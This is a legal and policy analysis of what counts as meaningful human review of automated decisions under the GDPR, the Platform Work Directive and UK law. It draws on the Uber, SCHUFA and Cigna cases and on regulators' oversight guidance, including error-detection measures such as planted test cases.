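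The GDPR does not define how much human involvement is enough. Guidelines from the Article 29 Working Party, a body of European data protection authorities, require meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, who should consider all the relevant data. The Working Party revised the guidelines in February 2018, and its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed them. Levitina (2024) notes in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that an organisation still falls under Article 22 if it applies automated profiles to people and its staff have no substantial influence on the outcome.

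An organisation can document a reviewer's authority and competence in advance, but whether she considered the relevant data depends on what she did in each case. The benefits caseworker who reads just the ten-page AI assessment sees only what the system selected from the interview notes and medical letters. If the system left out a letter that would have changed the result, she has not considered all the relevant data, however carefully she read the assessment.

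The guidelines do not bind courts, and some scholars once thought that minimal human involvement would be enough, relying on a 2014 German judgment about credit scores under the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR. Lazcoz and de Hert reject that view because it would leave Article 22 with almost no effect. They also note that the Amsterdam District Court adopted the "meaningful" standard in three cases about Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. Yet that court then accepted Uber's description of its human review, and the drivers appealed.

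### Uber's fraud reviewers

Uber sent four drivers messages saying it had deactivated their accounts for fraud. Three of the messages gave no specifics, and Uber told all four drivers that the decision was final.

Uber said software only started the process. According to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two members of an operational risk team then made the final decision. Under internal protocols, they had to consider other facts as well as the software's information. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* adds that both employees had to agree. Based on this explanation, the District Court found in 2021 that the human involvement was meaningful.

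On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four drivers, holding that the decisions about them were solely automated and breached Article 22. It found that Uber had not explained how its staff had influenced the decisions, and it saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. Uber said its risk team in Kraków investigated every case by hand, but the court concluded that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Turner 2023). According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a temporarily blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent.

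The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, which the court considered enough to make human intervention plausible. An interview can give a reviewer information the software never had, such as the reason for a detour. It is therefore reasonable evidence that the reviewer could reach a different conclusion, though it doesn't prove the reviewer was willing to.

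BDK Advokati concludes from the ruling that people must have a real opportunity to give their view before a decision based on automated processing. The ruling can be read more narrowly. Article 22 expressly requires such an opportunity only under the contract and consent exceptions, and the court may have treated contact with the driver only as evidence of a real review. Still, a deployer that never speaks to the people it decides about will need other evidence that its review is real.

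As described, Uber's procedure seemed strong. It required two reviewers to agree and instructed them to look beyond the software. The District Court accepted this description, but the Court of Appeal looked for evidence that the reviewers had followed the procedure in these cases. A second reviewer adds little if both reviewers see the same fraud alert and neither investigates further.

### Why drivers could not see the review

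The drivers also asked how Uber matched drivers with passengers and set fares, and how Ola calculated a "fraud probability score", according to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on all three appeal rulings. WageIndicator's *April 2023* entry on Ola also mentions the "earning profile" that the company kept on each driver.

The Court of Appeal granted most of these requests. It required the companies to disclose the factors behind the decisions and the relative weight of those factors at an aggregated level, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. It rejected the argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything. Uber did not comply in time, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*,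 2023).

But the court limited this right to information to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Its rulings for the drivers therefore imply that Article 22 covered the deactivations and some of the systems that set fares, allocated rides and scored drivers. They also mean that a company does not owe the person the same account of the system's logic if a human meaningfully reviews the decision. Metikoš criticises this result because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally makes. In 2020 the Austrian data protection authority granted a request for such information even though the decision was not fully automated.

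The narrower reading also makes token review hard to detect. A company that believes, or claims, that its staff review every case may tell the person nothing about the automated system. The person then has little reason to suspect that Article 22 applies and little evidence to challenge the claim. Levitina would require organisations to tell people about the automated system in every case, and to explain how far humans take part and how they work with it.

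### When the score is the decision

In the Uber case, the reviewers and the software belonged to the same company, but credit scoring usually involves two organisations. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sends it to a bank, which accepts or refuses the application.

A woman known in the case as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose the individual factors and their weights. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

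The CJEU rejected that division in December 2023. It held that the score itself is a decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court found that the score met the three conditions. A "decision" could include the result of a calculation. The processing was automated because SCHUFA's software profiled the applicant. The effect was significant because, according to the German court's findings, a bank almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

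The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the rules for automated decisions would not apply to SCHUFA, even though its calculation largely determined the result. SCHUFA would then not have to explain the logic of its scores, and the bank could not do so either, because it generally doesn't have the information.

The judgment did not ban credit scoring. SCHUFA could still rely on one of the exceptions, and the CJEU left it to the German court to decide whether Germany's data protection statute provided a valid one. The German court had already expressed serious doubts because the statute regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

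For a deployer whose staff sign off on scores, the judgment places the relevant decision earlier, when the score is produced. The Court considered only how SCHUFA produced the score and how heavily banks relied on it, not what bank employees did with an application afterward. The score can therefore be a solely automated decision even if a loan officer signs the refusal. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* similarly notes that humans may have been involved but followed the scores in almost all credit decisions.

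It is less clear how far this reasoning extends to a system that the deployer runs itself. When the logistics company ranks its own applicants, no outside agency holds information that the company lacks, so the Court's argument about a gap in protection is weaker. But the broad meaning of "decision" does not depend on that argument. If the recruiter never opens applications ranked below 30th, a court could treat the ranking as the decision on those applicants. On the day of the judgment, the Hamburg data protection commissioner compared AI systems with credit agencies because both often do preparatory work for someone else's decision, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*.

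People who often agree with a score may not be relying on it. Suppose a lender's system marks 1,000 applications as too risky and loan officers refuse 970 of them. The officers may be following the score, or they may be reaching the same conclusion from the applicants' accounts and payslips. To check, the lender could have other officers decide the same applications without seeing the score. If the second group refused about 960, the score would seem to have made little difference. If they refused only 600, the score would probably have changed hundreds of outcomes, and the signatures on the original refusals would be poor evidence of human judgement.

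PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* advises companies that want to avoid this result to document how much weight they give the score against other criteria. It warns particularly against using a score as a knock-out criterion. Anyone below the threshold then fails regardless of what else is in the file, and a human who applies the threshold has no more influence than the software would.

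### Rulings since SCHUFA

Regulators and courts have applied the judgment outside banking. In September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority considered the case of an energy supplier that had confirmed a customer's online application and then rejected it within about a minute. datenschutz-notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that the authority reconstructed the process and found that no human was involved. The supplier had relied decisively on a score from the credit agency KSV1870, so the authority prohibited the agency from calculating and transmitting the customer's scores for automated decisions without consent. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld a regulator's order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

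Other rulings concern what people can learn about their scores. In 2025, the Court of Justice required in case C-203/22 an explanation that lets people understand which of their data the automated process used and how, according to heise online's *ECJ*. That November, the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which had referred the SCHUFA case, applied a similar standard to a score of 85.96 per cent. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the court found SCHUFA's generic explanation inadequate because it omitted the specific factors and weights behind the score.

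Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a more cautious approach on 21 October 2026. According to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026), it overturned judgments in four cases in which people had demanded more information from SCHUFA, and sent the cases back to Dresden for a new hearing. Nicolas (2026) explains in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that what matters is whether a company's contract decision depends decisively on the score. The court also clarified what people must set out when they claim the information, Schebitz (2026) notes in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*.

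That condition follows from the SCHUFA judgment, but it can be hard for a borrower to meet. A refused borrower usually knows the outcome and perhaps the score, but not how the bank weighed the score. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"), warns against dismissing the rulings as outdated just because SCHUFA is already replacing its old scoring model. In her view, the rulings set a dangerous course.

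### The 2026 Uber fine and the proposal to amend Article 22

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over account deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The case began when 171 French drivers complained to a human rights organisation. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority, states that the Dutch authority found no human intervention in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, or in temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings.

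Uber is appealing the fine. It told Reuters that its policies include human review and a chance to dispute suspensions, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. Sterling (2026), in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, also reports that Uber called the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

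The fine shows that a regulator may treat even a temporary suspension as significant when it stops a driver from earning money through the app. It also shows why a later appeal can't replace earlier review. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." The fine adds little to the definition of meaningful review because the authority found no review to assess.

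In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the individual right in Article 22 with a list of conditions under which automated decisions are lawful. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that, under the proposal, an organisation could decide by automated means alone even if a human could make the decision. That would strengthen the contract exception. At present, a borrower can argue that automation is not "necessary" for a loan contract if an employee could have made the same decision. The proposal was still pending when the Dutch authority announced its fine, and it is separate from the 2026 amendment that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules.

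A broader contract exception would let lenders automate refusals openly, so they would have less reason to stage a token review before each one. Applicants' protection would then depend more on review after a complaint.

### Platform workers

Directive (EU) 2024/2831, the Platform Work Directive, sets more specific rules for companies such as Uber that organise work through an app. Its rules on automated management protect self-employed people as well as employees. They cover decisions that an automated system takes or supports, so a platform can't avoid them by adding a human to the process.

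Article 10 requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years and with workers' representatives, how individual decisions affect the people who work through them. If the evaluation shows a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, the platform must take the necessary steps, which can include changing the system or stopping its use.

Platforms must have enough staff for this oversight. The overseers must have the necessary competence, training and authority, including authority to override automated decisions, and the directive protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing the job. The AI Act also requires competence, training and authority, but Article 26 contains no such protection. An overseer who restores many suspended accounts may annoy managers who want to reduce fraud losses, and she is unlikely to use her authority if she expects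 to lose her job for it.

The directive requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any decision that causes equivalent harm. Unlike Article 22, this rule has no exception for consent or contractual necessity. But the directive doesn't define what it means for a human to take a decision. If a platform's employee clicks "confirm" on every suspension the software proposes, a court will have to decide whether the employee took those decisions, and the Amsterdam ruling gives it a reason to consider more than the click itself.

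Under Article 11, workers can ask for an explanation of a decision and discuss it with a contact person who has the competence and authority to do so. For serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing payment, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Workers can also request a review, and the platform must give a sufficiently precise and substantiated reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed their rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, offer compensation.

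Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A driver in a state that missed the deadline generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private platform, so a company that operates in several member states has to check the law in each. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in every member state.

Workers are still testing how far Article 22 reaches. In a Dutch class action against Uber, the foundation WIE International claims that the company's automated systems for setting drivers' pay and allocating rides breach the article. Decisions about pay and allocation are much harder to review individually than deactivations, because a platform makes them for every ride, often within seconds.

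### What a deployer must be able to prove

The GDPR's accountability principle requires a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to demonstrate that it complies. A deployer that claims its decisions fall outside Article 22 therefore needs evidence of human involvement. Uber's protocols described what reviewers were supposed to do but did not show what anyone had done in the three drivers' cases.

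If the logistics company rejects the applicant ranked 310th, it should be able to show that the recruiter opened the application before the rejection took effect, had the authority to move the applicant up, and considered information that could have changed the result. Figures on how often recruiters depart from the ranking, and why, would help. If they never depart from it, the company should be able to explain why, for instance by testing how recruiters assess applications without seeing the rank.

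Lazcoz and de Hert argue that human intervention won't work unless the organisation also governs the people who intervene. They want organisations to examine the intervention before introducing it and for as long as the system runs, using the data protection impact assessment, the GDPR's procedure for analysing risky uses of personal data. Levitina would extend the assessment to the reviewers' own qualifications and performance, because the GDPR requires meaningful intervention but sets no detailed standards for the people who provide it. The Uber case supports this argument because the court found that evidence such as records of past reviews was missing. An impact assessment can still describe a review that nobody performs, so it needs data from actual cases.

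Good evidence of human influence under Article 22 is not enough to show that a deployer complies with the AI Act. Article 22's ban does not apply if a human had real influence on the particular decision. The AI Act's duties apply however much the human contributes, and they cover the whole arrangement, including whether people can effectively oversee the system.

The logistics company could therefore comply with one law and breach the other. If a recruiter reads all 400 applications and decides for herself, the rejections fall outside Article 22. But once the high-risk rules apply, the company breaches Article 26 if it has never trained her to oversee the system and nobody monitors it. If the company trains her well, gives her full authority and monitors the system every month, but she rejects the bottom 300 applicants without reading their applications, those rejections are probably still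 solely automated decisions.

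## How data protection regulators test human oversight

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found too little evidence that Uber's reviewers had influenced decisions about three drivers, but it did not have to describe a good review in general. Since March 2025, the EDPS, the Dutch and British data protection authorities, and a worldwide assembly of regulators have each set out what makes human involvement meaningful.

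These documents carry little legal force. The EDPS states that its September 2025 TechDispatch paper offers no legal interpretation. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, is a self-assessment tool for the EU's own institutions and is "not designed to be used as a formal compliance assessment tool". An institution's answers therefore prove neither compliance with the law nor a breach of it.

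The Dutch authority's tool consists mainly of questions for the people who design and carry out reviews. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) is the consultation draft, from March 2025. The final version keeps the draft's four parts: people, technology and design, process, and governance. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) dates the final version to 23 July and describes its contents as requirements. The authority's own announcement, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), presents them as practical help. But the authority also cites the tool in a letter about what it expects of the Dutch tax administration, so organisations would be unwise to treat it as optional.

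The British guidance comes closest to a legal test, because it interprets the words of a statute.

### Four conditions, applied to one caseworker

The EDPS bases its advice on the paper *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024), which sets out four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs causal power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS treats all four as necessary.

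A benefits caseworker might receive a ten-page assessment with a false warning of suicidal thoughts on page seven. A reject button gives her some causal power, since she can keep the assessment out of the file. But if rejecting it only makes the system write a new draft from the same notes, the false warning may come back, and she cannot remove it permanently.

Access to knowledge means that the reviewer can open the interview notes and find the passage about the applicant's brother. Knowing how the system tends to fail also helps her. If she knows that it confuses applicants with their relatives, she will check statements about health and family more closely than the rent figures.

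Self-control is the ability to decide what to do and carry it out. A caseworker on her thirtieth file of the day may have an override button and the notes she needs, but no longer be able to concentrate well enough to use them. The EDPS calls self-control "agency" and explains it as being able to override the system when appropriate. That wording nearly repeats the condition about causal power and does not distinguish a rested reviewer from an exhausted one, although the EDPS discusses fatigue and workload elsewhere in the paper.

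A caseworker has fitting intentions if she is trying to protect applicants from harm. The EDPS gives a counterexample in Robodebt, an Australian system that compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data between 2016 and 2019 and generated debt notices. In theory, staff had the power and understanding to override it, but management rewarded them for volume, and many processed notices without a proper review. An employer can't inspect a caseworker's intentions directly, but it can check the targets it has given her, which probably predict her behaviour better than what she says about her motives.

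The EDPS does not make individual overseers solely responsible for meeting these conditions. Most of the work falls to the city, because it chooses the software, the training and the daily number of files.

### Assumptions the EDPS rejects

Much of the EDPS's paper explains why organisations expect too much of overseers. Organisations often assume that staff who are allowed to override a system are able to do so. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers could change the category, but few did. Many had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens adds that the staff handbook warned that the system recorded every change. A trainer also told advisers not to correct profiles because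 the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves.

Another assumption, that the system will refer difficult cases to a person, is often wrong because many systems can't detect the limits of their competence and some have no way to refer a case even when their uncertainty is high. The EDPS would want a welfare system to alert a human when, for example, income records conflict with what the applicant declared. Without such alerts, the caseworker can't assume that a file with no warning is straightforward.

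The EDPS also says that explanations do not always help. An explanation can account for routine results without revealing when the system faces a case it cannot handle reliably, and a coherent explanation can make a wrong result more convincing. The paper cites an experiment in which clinicians chose treatments less accurately when wrong recommendations came with simple explanations. A fluent ten-page assessment carries a similar risk, because its reasons for refusing the applicant may sound convincing even if the facts behind them are false.

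The paper also revives an argument the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made in 1983. Organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to monitor the machine. The operator can't check in real time that the machine is following its rules, and can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. This argument fits a caseworker who sees only the finished text better than one who can also consult the notes, because the notes let her check many of the facts herself. But checking them takes much of the time the system was supposed to save.

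Finally, the EDPS holds that human oversight cannot make up for a defective system. Providers of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, assumed that oncologists would catch its mistakes, but many of them lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge it. As a rule of thumb, the EDPS's checklist states that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm should not be used until it is fixed.

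### When a signed decision still counts as automated

The EDPS proposes a presumption of automation where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, meaning that the deployer should treat the system as if it ran autonomously and apply effective oversight to it. The EDPS gives the example of a tool that Durham police in England introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the rating.

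This resembles the CJEU's reasoning in the SCHUFA case, but the EDPS's presumption is only design advice, and the EDPS expressly avoids claiming that recommendation systems are automated decision systems. The paper does not quantify heavy reliance, but it reports that Spanish police followed the VioGén system's assessments of domestic violence risk in 95 per cent of cases. The EDPS concedes that such agreement may reflect trust in a good tool, but thinks auditors should then ask whether officers still exercise their own judgement.

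The EDPS's remedy for weak human oversight is more human oversight, which is somewhat circular. The remedy makes sense only if the new oversight works differently, for instance if officers record their own assessment before they see the rating.

UK law addresses the same problem by statute. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR and defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026) dates the change to 5 February 2026.

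The Act leaves "meaningful" to interpretation. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, published a draft interpretation on 31 March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists five things the human should do or have:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
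- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The list is not exhaustive, and the human should apply it to every decision about a person. The human must be involved before the organisation applies the decision, and the organisation should record that involvement. Designing the system or entering data for it to process does not count as involvement. The ICO would therefore not count the work of a clerk who enters an applicant's rent and income and then posts whatever letter the system produces.

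Failing this test has milder consequences in Britain than in the EU, where Article 22 bans significant decisions based solely on automated processing in principle. The ICO's draft generally lets organisations make these decisions, with restrictions on special category data, such as health data, and on one legal basis for processing. Organisations must still provide safeguards, including a way to obtain human intervention and contest the decision. A British lender whose loan officers have no real influence on decisions can therefore often acknowledge that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards, while an EU lender may have to change its process.

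In the draft impact assessment for the guidance, the ICO (2026) notes evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The draft will feed into a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

### How far the reviewer must look beyond the system

Two similar examples show how the British and Dutch approaches differ. In the ICO's example, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the system's data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. In the Dutch example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the assessor notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day.

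The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, considers it central that assessors can correct an algorithm's result using facts the algorithm didn't have. An algorithm may read a misplaced comma as a suspiciously large sum, or an empty address field as a sign of fraud when the person's address is protected. Assessors should be able to judge whether further information matters. If they aren't free to do that, the decision might still count as solely automated.

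The ICO's last criterion is narrower if read literally, because it refers to the data and factors on which the decision was based. A manager could satisfy it without asking the employee anything. A stricter reading that also treats the employee's reasons as relevant factors would fit better with the ICO's demand for real control over the result.

However, the Dutch authority wants assessors to limit the information they collect, because requests for more can burden the person, data protection law restricts what organisations may gather, and human reviewers have their own biases. The EDPS's checklist similarly favours screens that mask sensitive data unless the reviewer strictly needs it. In the caseworker's file, the passage about the brother's mental health is sensitive, but it is the evidence she needs, and a system that hid it to protect privacy would leave the false warning in place.

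### Accepting, rejecting or modifying

In September 2025, regulators from many countries adopted the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems*. Canada's privacy commissioner submitted it, and its co-sponsors included the European Data Protection Supervisor and authorities in France, Ireland, Hong Kong and Korea. The US Federal Trade Commission abstained, for reasons not given in the resolution.

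The Assembly names six factors that may affect whether oversight is meaningful. The overseer needs agency, meaning enough control and independence to act without fear of repercussions. She also needs a clear role, relevant knowledge and expertise, and resources such as time, information and access to colleagues. Oversight must happen early enough for her to act before the decision affects the person concerned. The organisation should evaluate her on how diligently she worked, regardless of the decision's outcome, and should itself remain accountable for the decision.

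A clear role is the factor that matters most for the design of controls. An overseer may have to assess a decision the system has already made, "accept, reject or modify" its recommendation, or treat the output as one input among many. The caseworker's two buttons let her accept or reject but not modify. The Assembly only asks organisations to make clear which role applies, so the lack of a modify option does not put the city in breach. But a job description that told her to correct assessments would be misleading if her software did not let her do so.

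Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that an algorithm can limit assessors by offering only a yes/no choice where they might previously have found a tailored solution. It reasons that a decision becomes more automated the more the human has to adapt to the algorithm. It also wants designers to consider letting assessors correct, add or disregard data. In one of its examples, a manager sees at once that a performance alert concerns the wrong employee, but nobody has shown the manager how to change the entry.

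The draft distinguishes between an algorithm that supplies information for part of a decision and one that delivers a complete result for a human to check. The authority considers checking a complete result less meaningful, especially if nobody can tell how the algorithm reached it, because the algorithm has essentially already made the decision. But a thorough analysis at that stage can still be meaningful. The benefits system delivers a complete result, including a recommendation. If the city had it prepare only a chronology of the applicant's payments and appointments, the caseworker would form the recommendation herself.

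The EDPS is less demanding about controls. Its advice on training gives "approving or rejecting the output" as an example of what operators may have to do, and adds that they might have to explain a rejection. Elsewhere it demands effective means to intervene, and its checklist includes easily accessible override buttons, neither of which excludes an approve-or-reject control.

### Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

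The most useful part of the EDPS's checklist replaces descriptions of oversight with figures. It proposes that organisations track the error detection rate and how often staff override the system, and report the results to management.

An override rate is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose the city's caseworkers reject 20 out of 1,000 assessments in a month. If the system made 22 serious errors, the caseworkers may have caught nearly all of them, but if it made 200, they missed most of them. The city doesn't know how many errors there were, so it can't tell which happened.

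An organisation can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by planting outputs it knows to be wrong and seeing whether reviewers object. The EDPS suggests regular "anomaly injections", and both the Global Privacy Assembly and the Dutch authority borrow the idea of the mystery shopper. If a city plants 50 wrong assessments and its caseworkers catch 15, their detection rate is 30 per cent. If they also rejected 20 of the system's real assessments, that would suggest about 67 real errors (20 ÷ 0.3), of which about 47 were missed. This estimate assumes that all 20 rejections were justified and that the planted errors were as hard to spot as real ones. If the planted errors were easier to spot, the caseworkers' true detection rate would be lower and the number of missed errors higher.

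Airports already use a similar test, in which software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they caught or missed them. The EDPS recommends this method because people become less vigilant when real threats are rare. In a benefits office, someone must remove the planted files before they affect anyone, and the checklist allows such tests only when they will not harm individuals or the operators' performance.

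For serious decisions, such as disciplinary proceedings or the withdrawal of funds, the checklist calls for more than one person to review independently, with a procedure for settling disagreements. The EDPS's earlier paper describes two ways to do this. The second person can review the first one's decision, or both can assess the case without knowing the other's conclusion. Two independent caseworkers who each catch 30 per cent of errors would together catch about 51 per cent (1 − 0.7²). The real figure would probably be lower, since an error that is hard for one person to spot is often hard for the other.

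The checklist also proposes a maximum workload for each shift, no other duties during oversight work, and breaks after demanding decisions, but gives no numbers. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens explains that there is no ideal time per case because it depends on the decision. It advises designers to go through the process several times with assessors to find out how long they need. If a careful review of a ten-page assessment takes 25 minutes, a caseworker with six hours for reviews can handle about 14 a day. A quota of 30 would give an auditor good reason to doubt the quality of the checks.

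Measuring oversight can weaken it. The Assembly wants overseers to document their decisions, particularly when they reject the system's, and the EDPS wants organisations to record and analyse all overrides. But the Polish advisers avoided corrections partly because they knew the system recorded them. The Dutch authority warns of this chilling effect and thinks it depends on how an organisation conducts and explains its monitoring. Requiring a short reason for approvals as well as rejections might help, since agreeing with the system would no longer involve less paperwork than disagreeing.

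The EDPS presents a proposal by Laux (2023) for "institutionalised distrust", which assumes that managers can fail too. An organisation would have to justify its use of the system, rotate supervisors, have groups make oversight decisions and keep each body's mandate narrow. People could challenge the oversight in court, and the organisation would disclose whether its oversight is genuine or symbolic and how well it performs in tests. The EDPS cautions that an organisation with biased norms may reproduce them in its committees.

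### Decisions that nobody reviews

All of these measures depend on a person seeing the decision. The Global Privacy Assembly concedes that meaningful oversight may be impossible when a system makes decisions too quickly or too often for anyone to realistically monitor each one. It suggests alternatives such as analysing samples.

The ICO's draft rejects sampling as a way to show meaningful involvement, because with ad hoc spot-checks "some automated decisions won't receive a check". This is compatible with the Assembly's position, which offers sampling as a substitute where meaningful oversight is impossible, without claiming that the two are equivalent. If a city reads one letter in ten, it may learn a lot about its system, but the other nine are still solely automated decisions under the ICO's test.

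The EDPS recommends sampling in both documents, and its checklist gives 10 per cent of logged decisions as an example. In its 2025 paper, it acknowledges that reviewers see the decisions only after they have taken effect and can miss faults that affect small groups. Suppose the system mishandles a rare type of pension, and 4 of the month's 1,000 applicants have one. A random 10 per cent sample has only about a 34 per cent chance of including any of the four (1 − 0.9⁴). The EDPS therefore advises organisations to sample across different groups and to look more closely where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. The city could review every file with an unusual pension.

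### What the tests mean for long generated text

The regulators agree that a reviewer needs time, training, information and real authority, and that the organisation can't pass its responsibility on to her. They differ most in what they count as success. The EDPS defines meaningful and effective oversight by its results, so a caseworker who reads every page carefully but misses a false warning has not provided it. Under the ICO's draft, the same reading could well be meaningful involvement, because the criteria concern her opportunity and ability to influence the decision. A deployer could therefore satisfy the ICO with good records of its procedure and still score badly on the EDPS's error detection rate.

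None of these documents explains how to review a long generated text. Their examples are mostly scores, flags, categories and yes/no decisions, and the EDPS's 2025 paper mentions large language models only to illustrate how opaque modern systems are. The Dutch authority has since addressed generative AI separately. Digital Government's *Working with generative AI?* (2026), a Dutch government notice, describes two new resources, one on how the GDPR applies to generative AI systems and one on whether and how an organisation should adopt one.

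Deployers can still use the existing tests as a guide, but not all of them transfer easily. The ICO's draft concerns a reviewer's influence over the decision. If the caseworker changes the refusal to an approval but can't delete the false warning, she has clearly influenced the decision, but the warning stays in the file, where another official may rely on it next year. The Assembly's word "modify" and the Dutch warning about binary choices better support letting her edit the text, although neither specifies how much she should be able to change.

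The EDPS's figures also need a new unit of measurement, because one assessment can contain several errors. If a caseworker finds one of three false statements, the city has to decide whether that counts as detecting the error. It would learn more by planting one false sentence in each of several otherwise accurate assessments and counting how many of those sentences reviewers find. This test is hard to score if reviewers can only approve or reject an assessment, because a rejection doesn't show whether they spotted the planted sentence or objected to something else. They would at least have to state their reason for rejecting it.

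When caseworkers can edit drafts freely, the override rate can instead be misleadingly high. A caseworker who softens the tone of every draft would seem to override the system constantly, and under the checklist's rule of thumb the city might conclude that the system is unfit for use. The city would have to count corrections of fact separately from changes of style. The confidence score that the checklist calls for next to each output is also too coarse, since a caseworker can't tell from one score for ten pages which page to check.

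The EDPS's advice to collect feedback from affected people may be more useful for long texts than for scores. An applicant can rarely tell whether a risk score of 72 is right, but would immediately notice that the assessment had attributed a brother's suicidal thoughts to them. The Assembly also suggests that overseers should, where appropriate, be able to ask the person clarifying questions. But the applicant could correct the error only if the city showed them the assessment or asked about the warning, and a refusal letter that mentions only income would not give them that chance.

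## American health insurers: denials signed in bulk

An insurer's decision not to pay for a blood test contains little more than a patient, a test, a diagnosis and a denial. An approve-or-reject control suits an output that short, provided the reviewer looks at the case behind it. The number of cases makes this review difficult for American health insurers.

Private insurers in the United States generally pay only for care that is "medically necessary". Many states require a doctor employed by the insurer to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna, which covers or administers health plans for about 18 million people, calls these doctors medical directors.

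### What Cigna's doctors signed

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". They relied on internal records and interviews with former staff. Cigna had listed tests and treatments, each with the diagnoses that justified it. When a doctor's bill arrived, software compared the procedure with the diagnosis. If they did not match, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director, who signed such denials in batches. The letter to the patient carried the medical director's name.

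According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. At 1.2 seconds each, that would take about 40 hours. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

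The savings depended on that speed. Former executives said an ordinary denial, which passes through a nurse and a medical director, can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna used to pay many small bills without question. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected this to add about 17,800 denials a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial, which is less than an individual review would have cost.

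Doctors could agree with the software on a whole batch of claims with one click, but to disagree about a single claim, they would presumably have had to pick it out and open the patient's file. Former Cigna doctors said the claims came without basic details such as the patient's gender. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared, a practice similar to, but milder than, the workload quotas that European regulators warn about.

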